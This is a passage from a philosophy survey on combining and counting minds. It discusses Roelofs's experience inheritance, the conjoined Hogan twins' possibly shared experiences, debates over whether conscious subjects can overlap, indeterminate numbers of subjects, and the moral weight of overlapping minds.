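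In the post, Roelofs also gives a condition for when a whole has the experiences of its parts, called Conditional Experience Inheritance. If a part has an experience that plays a certain functional role, the whole shares that experience, in the same or a similar role, to the extent that the part's connections to the rest of the whole let the experience respond to, control and coordinate with other events in the whole. A person shares their brain's experiences because the brain responds to what happens to them and controls what they do. The solar system contains the same brain but does not share its experiences, because the brain has virtually no effect on how the solar system behaves.

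Roelofs then imagines a body with one brain in its head and another in its foot. If the two brains work together to control the body, the whole body has both sets of experiences, and there are three subjects. But the whole body's experiences, unlike an ordinary person's, are not unified. The Unity Thesis rules out such a subject, which has several experiences at once but does not feel them together. The condition suggests that the patient in the keyring experiment would similarly have both the experience of "ring", which controls speech and the right hand, and the experience of "key", which controls the left hand, without having the two together.

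The condition leaves out whatever joins experiences into one conscious whole. Roelofs admits to having no well-developed theory of this, and describes the term "phenomenal binding" as "just a label marking my ignorance". In a comment under the post, Roelofs explains that inheritance concerns which experiences a subject has, while binding concerns how two experiences are related. Two well-trained people could steer one robot smoothly without their experiences being much more unified than in ordinary social life. Similarly, B.T.'s perfect scores show that his hemispheres exchange information, but do not by themselves show that his experiences are felt together. Roelofs says the book's link between binding and integrated information is only a placeholder. Until someone replaces it with a real analysis, nobody can say how much unity a particular operation removes.

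### The Hogan twins

Krista and Tatiana Hogan, born in October 2006, raise the same problem from the other direction. They are joined at the head, and a thin band of tissue connects their brains at the thalamus, a structure deep in each brain that relays signals from every sense except smell. *A case of shared consciousness* (Cochrane 2020) collects observers' reports about them. With her own eyes covered, Tatiana can report what either of Krista's eyes sees, and Krista can report what one of Tatiana's eyes sees. Krista dislikes the taste of ketchup that Tatiana is eating. Each can tell when and where someone touches the other, and each can move some of the limbs on the other's side. The twins also say they talk to each other in their heads.

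Their pains and emotions seem especially close. When an interviewer asked which of them gets the headache, Tatiana answered, "both of us, it's like… big". But after Tatiana hurt her buttock in a sledding accident, Krista said she had felt it and that it had not hurt her.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from television documentaries and newspaper articles. Cochrane found no thorough first-hand scientific report, and warns that documentaries tend to select striking moments. Simple tests could help. For example, an experimenter could check whether the twins converse silently by asking them to agree in their heads on a number between one and a thousand and then say it aloud at the same instant.

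Cochrane thinks the twins are two subjects. They have different preferences and sometimes fight, but Cochrane does not consider this decisive, crediting *Combining Minds* with the argument that separate personalities do not prove separate consciousnesses, or the reverse. Cochrane finds better evidence in the fact that each twin can move limbs that the other cannot, and so presumably has a feeling of control that the other lacks. Cochrane also cites a footnote in the book when discussing whether the twins threaten the privacy of experience. Roelofs raised the case with Schechter in a comment on *Self-Consciousness and "Split" Brains* at The Brains Blog. Schechter had said that the twins might not have "fully discrete minds", and Roelofs remarked that this suggests some overlap, although Schechter had only gone on to describe direct interactions between them.

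When someone strokes Krista's cheek and both twins feel it, they may share one token experience, or each may have her own. There could be two experiences because the signal branches before it becomes conscious in either brain, or because Krista's experience causes a copy in Tatiana. Cochrane argues that no practical test could tell these possibilities apart. The twins' reports could match perfectly even if they had separate experiences, and their reactions could differ even if they shared one, since one twin might attend to it more or like it less. In principle, a scientist could try to change how the sensation feels to one twin without changing it for the other, but this would take far finer control over the brain than anyone had when Cochrane wrote.

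Cochrane therefore argues from how brains work in general. There is no single place where the brain assembles everything and makes it conscious. Different areas process different aspects of what we experience, and damaging or electrically stimulating an area affects the corresponding aspect. Cochrane infers that each aspect is usually located where the brain processes it, and that later areas do not need to copy it, since copying would be wasteful and evolution tends to reuse what already exists. Much of the processing of pain happens in the thalamus or before it, and Tatiana can receive the signal from a pain in Krista's arm only through Krista's thalamus. So if both twins feel the pain, one stretch of processing in Krista's brain supplies part of what both feel, and that part is a single experience with two subjects. Later processing, such as working out exactly where the pain is, may still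 differ between them.

The argument is weakest where it moves from a shared location to a shared experience. On several leading theories, processing in the thalamus becomes conscious only by interacting with other areas, which the twins do not share. Cochrane replies that where a content is located is separate from what makes it conscious, and that the content is the essential part of the experience. Someone who thinks the interaction is also essential will say that the twins have two experiences with a shared component. Cochrane concedes that sharing is impossible if consciousness is entirely the integration of information across a whole brain. The argument makes sharing a reasonable hypothesis about the twins, but it depends on a contested view of consciousness and needs better data.

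### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that Cochrane is right about the stroke on Krista's cheek, so that both twins share one token experience of it, *s*. Krista feels *s* together with *a*, a feeling of moving her left arm, and Tatiana feels *s* together with *b*, a feeling of moving her right arm. Neither twin has the other's arm experience.

Tatiana then has an experience, *s*, that is phenomenally unified with an experience she lacks, *a*, and Krista also has *s*, which is unified with an experience she lacks, *b*. If Roelofs is right about how unified experiences affect one another, both *a* and *b* can affect how *s* feels, and *s* feels the same to both twins. Cochrane's version of sharing is more restrictive because it requires *s* to have a character of its own that neither *a* nor *b* alters, much as a D is the same note whether one listener hears it with an F sharp or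 another with an F natural.

So far there are only two subjects. The principles about subsumption and ownership require someone to have *a* and *s* together, which Krista does, and someone to have *s* and *b* together, which Tatiana does. This is partial unity spread across two people, because *s* is unified with both *a* and *b*, but nothing yet implies that *a* and *b* are unified with each other. If they were, so that all three were felt together, some subject would have to have all three. Krista lacks *b* and Tatiana lacks *a*, so this would be a third subject. Anyone who agrees with Bayne that partial unity is inconceivable and accepts that the twins share *s* is committed to this third subject.

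In the 2016 paper, Roelofs says that unity between subjects always involves a composite subject, but there, as in the brain-implant case, neither of the two subjects has both experiences. Here Krista has both *a* and *s*. Weak exclusivity still requires the twins to overlap, since they share *s*, but the overlap could be brain tissue that is not itself a subject. Neither twin would then have another subject as a part, and there would be unity between subjects without a composite one. Roelofs's statement would still hold if the shared tissue were a subject, because each twin would then be composite. It would also hold if *a* and *b* were unified and the third subject had the twins as parts. A critic may reply that the unity of *a* and *s* is just ordinary unity within Krista, and that Tatiana also has one of the two experiences. This is accurate, but it grants that a subject's experience can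 be unified with one that the subject does not have.

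## How many minds there are when minds overlap

When Krista's cheek was stroked, there were two subjects if *a* and *b* were not unified and three if they were. Both counts assume that subjects can overlap, in which case even an ordinary person may contain a great many subjects. If subjects can't overlap, each twin has her own copy of the sensation, and we can count minds as we count people in a room.

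### The case against overlap

Integrated information theory forbids overlapping minds. It ties consciousness to integrated information, or phi, which roughly measures how far a system's own state constrains its past and future through the causal connections among its parts. Almost anything with interacting parts has some phi, so if phi were enough for consciousness, neurons, molecules and galaxies would be conscious. The theory therefore adds that a conscious system must have more phi than any system that overlaps it. Under this exclusion postulate, "of any overlapping set of elements, only one set can be conscious".

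In the draft paper *Why Consciousness Can't Overlap*, Mørch (2025) accepts the exclusion postulate but not the usual defense of it. Tononi and colleagues derive it from the observation that every experience has definite borders. As Chalmers has pointed out, this doesn't follow. A country has definite borders, and so does each of its provinces. Tononi and Christof Koch also appeal to parsimony, but someone who already believes in a whole takes on no further commitment by believing in its parts.

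Mørch offers a different argument, which can be set out as follows:

1. A subject is either a thing distinct from its experiences or just a bundle of experiences that are unified with one another.
2. We should not believe in the distinct thing. As Hume observed, we never find it in experience, and relations among experiences can account for unity without it.
3. If a subject is a bundle, its experiences are all unified with one another and are not unified with any experience outside the bundle.
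4. There is only one kind of phenomenal unity.
5. Suppose that one subject is the bundle of A, B and C, and that a smaller subject is the bundle of A and B. The larger subject exists only if A and B are unified with C. The smaller one exists only if they are not.
6. This is a contradiction, so the two subjects cannot both exist.

Gregory Miller found the contradiction in 2018, but thought that a defender of overlap could escape it by making unity relative to a subject. A and B would then be closed off from C for the smaller subject and unified with C for the larger one. Mørch replies that this treats subjects as distinct from their experiences, contrary to premise 2. Mørch concedes that if subjects were distinct in this way, overlap would be consistent, since two subjects could have the same experience. The only remaining objection would then be that we don't need to posit such subjects,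 especially several for one experience.

Roelofs would have to deny premise 3. Between-subjects unity conflicts with it because S1 has e1 but lacks e2, even though the two are unified. *Combining Minds* defends a definition on which any set of mutually unified experiences makes up a subject, even if the set leaves out other experiences unified with them. My hunger and one of the sounds I hear would then together make up a subject, and so would my visual experience minus one "pixel". Roelofs softens this by saying that they are subjects only in a minimal sense, without the psychological structure of a person.

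Mørch recognizes that calling this result absurd would beg the question, and so compares what we can conceive. Nobody can conceive of a unified bundle of experiences, closed off from everything else, that has no subject, but I can easily conceive that my visual experience, which is unified with the rest of my experience, is not a subject in its own right. Mørch takes this as strong evidence that the boundary belongs in the definition, but it seems weaker than that. If a subject is nothing beyond its experiences, then once my visual experiences exist and are unified, there is nothing further for me to conceive of as absent. I may only be conceiving that they don't form a person, and Roelofs accepts that they don't.

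Mørch's reason for premise 3 also supports only a weaker premise. Mørch notes that if A, B and C were all unified with a further experience D, the subject would be ABCD. This is a reason to include any experience that is unified with every member of the bundle, but it gives no reason to include one that is unified with only some of them. In the twins example, *b* is unified with *s* but not with *a*, so Krista's bundle of *a* and *s* meets this weaker requirement, as does Tatiana's bundle of *s* and *b*. Mørch concludes that the twins cannot share token experiences and that Lockwood's partial unity model is false, but both conclusions need the stronger premise. The weaker one rules out only minds nested inside other minds, which would still exclude the composite subjects on which Roelofs relies.

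### One pain with three subjects

Nested minds are hard to avoid if people are material objects. Peter Unger noticed in 1980 that a cloud has no sharp edge, so many slightly different collections of droplets are equally good candidates for being the cloud. Segal (2025), in *Materialism and Mental Manyism*, applies the reasoning to people. If some collection of particles composes me, then many others that differ from it by a few particles also compose something. They are so like me that they should be conscious if I am, so there are millions of conscious subjects in my chair. Segal finds this absurd and treats it as an argument against materialism.

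Few people worry about the extra clouds. David Lewis suggested that in everyday life we count by near-identity, treating things that share almost all their parts as one. In 2022 Roelofs argued that there is no such thing as too many minds, and considered and rejected metaphysical, phenomenological and moral reasons for accepting many overlapping clouds but not many overlapping minds. The conclusion is modest, since a theory that implies many minds may still be false for some other reason.

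Roelofs denies that an experience's subjects are intrinsic to it. If they were, a second subject would need a second experience. The denial is compatible with the view that my consciousness is intrinsic to me, because my experiences can be in me without my being in each of them. It also helps with the phenomenological worry. If extra subjects don't change an experience, it would feel the same with a million subjects as with one, so my failure to notice the others is no evidence that they are absent.

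Sutton (2014), in *The Supervenience Solution to the Too-Many-Thinkers Problem*, argues that three subjects can be in pain without there being three pains, because pain is "non-summative" when the subjects share what produces it. To find the total for two things, we add what each has and subtract what they share, as with the weights of a body and its arm. Sutton argues that thinking must work the same way if it depends on the parts that do the thinking. Suppose a thinking object becomes part of a larger one while its own parts and their arrangement stay the same. If the amount of thinking then doubled, it would have changed without any change in what it depends on.

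Suppose an organism, its brain and a region of that brain are all subjects and share one pain. Counting each subject's pain separately gives three. We then subtract one for each of the three pairs that share the pain, which leaves zero, and add back one for the pain that all three share, so the total is 3 − 3 + 1 = 1. If the organism and the brain also share an itch that the region lacks, the separate counts are two, two and one, which add up to five, but there are only two experiences. There are three subjects in both cases.

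The arithmetic depends on the assumption that the pain is shared, so it can't prove that the pain is shared. Sutton admits in a footnote that the argument does not cover instances of properties, because an object's having a property depends partly on that object's existing. The person's being in pain and the body's being in pain are therefore two instances, even if there is one pain. Anyone who holds that a token experience is an instance of a property, as in the argument for strong exclusivity, will count three pains in the example. Defenders of the exclusion postulate will count one, but only because they hold that just one of the three systems is conscious.

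The example also assumes that the brain region is conscious. Blackmon (2016), in *Hemispherectomies and Independently Conscious Brain Regions*, defends a similar claim with medical evidence. In the Wada test, clinicians anesthetize one hemisphere of a patient's brain and test language and memory in the other, then repeat the procedure on the opposite side. The drug usually misses part of the hemisphere, but Blackmon notes that it can reach all of it. The patient seems conscious whichever side is awake. Some people who have had a whole hemisphere removed have finished college and held regular jobs. Their cases are easier to interpret than split-brain cases because there is no second hemisphere that could be supplying information to the first.

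Blackmon assumes that whether a physical thing is conscious depends only on its intrinsic physical properties. When the right hemisphere goes silent, the mind that remains belongs to the left hemisphere, and Blackmon argues that it was there beforehand. The same reasoning applies to the right hemisphere, so an ordinary person has at least three minds, counting the mind of the whole brain. The argument extends to smaller regions that a patient could lose. Blackmon doesn't try to determine whether any of these minds is unified.

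There are two objections to Blackmon's argument. First, the hemispheres normally exchange signals all the time, so silencing one changes what happens inside the other. Blackmon needs this change to be too small to bring a new mind into existence, which is plausible but hard to check. Second, a defender of exclusion will reject the assumption that a new mind requires an internal change, and say that the left hemisphere could become conscious just because a larger conscious system around it had ceased to exist. Mørch (2019), in *Is Consciousness Intrinsic?*, acknowledges that this is a problem, since consciousness seems to be intrinsic and having the most phi is not. In a later draft, Mørch suggests that we can keep consciousness intrinsic by denying that it is reducible to its physical correlate. Many neuroscientists would be reluctant to accept that for the sake of a simple way of counting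 minds.

### When there is no whole number

Both sides so far expect a definite number of subjects, whether one, three or several million. Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025), in *When Counting Conscious Subjects*, argue that the number need not be definite. They define a subject much as Mørch does, as a bundle of experiences that includes everything phenomenally unified with them. They choose this thin definition to make their claim harder to defend, since it is easy to believe that bodies or personalities could lack a definite number.

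Schwitzgebel and Nelson argue from the physical basis of consciousness. On global workspace theories, for instance, information is conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely enough for many other processes to use. They imagine a system whose processes form two clusters, one of three and one of four. Some information reaches both clusters, some reaches only one, and some reaches a single process in each. The theory implies no sharp line between one subject with patchy access to its information and two subjects who share some of it. They think most other naturalistic theories face similar cases, with integrated information theory as an exception. Its mathematics always yields a whole number of subjects, but a tiny structural difference can change that number enormously.

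The same difficulty arises between zero and one. If an embryo becomes a subject as it develops into a newborn, either it does so at an exact instant or there is a period when it is neither clearly a subject nor clearly not one. Schwitzgebel and Nelson find an exact instant hard to believe, because even freezing water passes through intermediate states. During an unclear period, they say, the number of subjects could be intermediate, such as exactly 0.36, or indeterminate, with no fact about whether it is zero or one.

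Segal finds it obvious that consciousness has no borderline cases. However faint it is, it is either present or absent, and a woozy person is definitely conscious of feeling woozy. This has some force against partial subjects between zero and one, but much less against indeterminacy between one and two, because experiences could definitely exist while it was unclear whether they formed one bundle. Another objection is that nobody can imagine being 1.34 subjects. Schwitzgebel and Nelson reply, much as Hurley did about partial unity, that there may be no single way it feels for us to imagine. If there is one, our failure to imagine it proves no more than our failure to imagine a bat's echolocation.

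In a review of *Combining Minds*, Schwitzgebel illustrates the problem with a simplified case from the book. Someone connects two minds bit by bit, perhaps over months, until they form a single mind that may be indistinguishable from an ordinary one. Either the two minds became one suddenly, in which case a tiny change in the wiring had a huge effect, or they merged gradually, in which case there was for a while no definite whole number of minds.

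Roelofs's panpsychist answer is that the number of subjects never changed. Every combination of things was already a subject, including the two minds together, and connecting them only made that subject more integrated. Schwitzgebel calls this solution "elegant, promiscuous, and bizarre". It gives a definite count, but the count is astronomical and the same before and after the merger, so it can't settle whether there are still two people, which is what most people would want to know. Schwitzgebel notes that indeterminacy returns on any approach once we count functionally coherent persons and not just thin subjects. He doesn't accept panpsychism, but argues that every developed theory of consciousness has some bizarre consequence, so bizarreness alone can't refute one.

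Artificial systems could make such cases common. In *Introspection in Group Minds, Disunities of Consciousness, and Indiscrete Persons*, Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2023) give the example of a mind in Ann Leckie's novel *Ancillary Justice* that is spread over many bodies and is neither definitely one subject nor definitely many.

### Whether more minds matter more

Jonathan Simon objects to overlapping minds on moral grounds. Segal presents the objection through two patients who need a kidney and are alike in every relevant way, except that one has a larger surface area. If minds overlap, that patient has more borderline particles and so contains more overlapping subjects, and we ought to choose that patient because we would save more conscious beings. In Mørch's report of Simon, people with more neurons would have higher moral status. Segal adds that bungee jumping would be a momentous decision,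 since millions of others would share the thrill and might share the death.

Roelofs answers that a principle such as "relieve the pain of more subjects if you can" is true only if we count subjects by near-identity. The millions of candidates in one chair then count as one, whatever the patient's size. Roelofs says everyday morality doesn't specify a method because we ordinarily assume that counting by strict identity and counting by near-identity give the same number. Segal replies that counting by strict identity is overwhelmingly plausible once someone raises the question. But if materialism implies millions of subjects per person, then everyone we have ever cared about was millions of subjects, and our moral principles developed while we counted those millions as one. That seems a good reason to keep counting them that way. Mørch agrees with Simon that minds do not overlap, but also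 doubts that the moral argument adds much, since the intuition behind it is no firmer than the original intuition against overlap.

Near-identity doesn't help with Blackmon's three minds, because a hemisphere is only about half of a brain. Here it matters more whether we count subjects or experiences. Sutton's first suggestion is to count pains rather than the beings who share them. Mørch attributes a similar proposal to a 2024 paper by Roelofs and Jeff Sebo. On this proposal, perhaps only token experiences matter morally, so a pain is no worse when more subjects share it. If the organism, its brain and the brain region share a pain, it counts once.

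Roelofs and Sebo are interested in technology that might soon connect two people's brains so that both have the same token pleasure or pain. They find that different examples produce different intuitions about how to count such shared experiences. When a person and their brain share a headache, counting it twice seems silly. But if two people who shared nothing else had one headache between them, many of us would want to say it was bad for both. Counting experiences is also little help in thinking about killing, where we usually count the individuals who lose their lives.

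It also does not make every hidden subject morally irrelevant. Crummett (2022), in *What if We Contain Multiple Morally Relevant Subjects?*, argues that typical adults may contain subjects whose experiences matter morally but who are not responsible for some or all of what the person does. If such a subject has experiences that the person lacks, those experiences are additional on either method of counting. Blackmon raises a possible case from epilepsy surgery, in which surgeons sometimes cut a hemisphere's connections to the other hemisphere and to the body but leave it in the skull. If that hemisphere is still conscious, it is cut off from the world, and the patient could not report what it feels.
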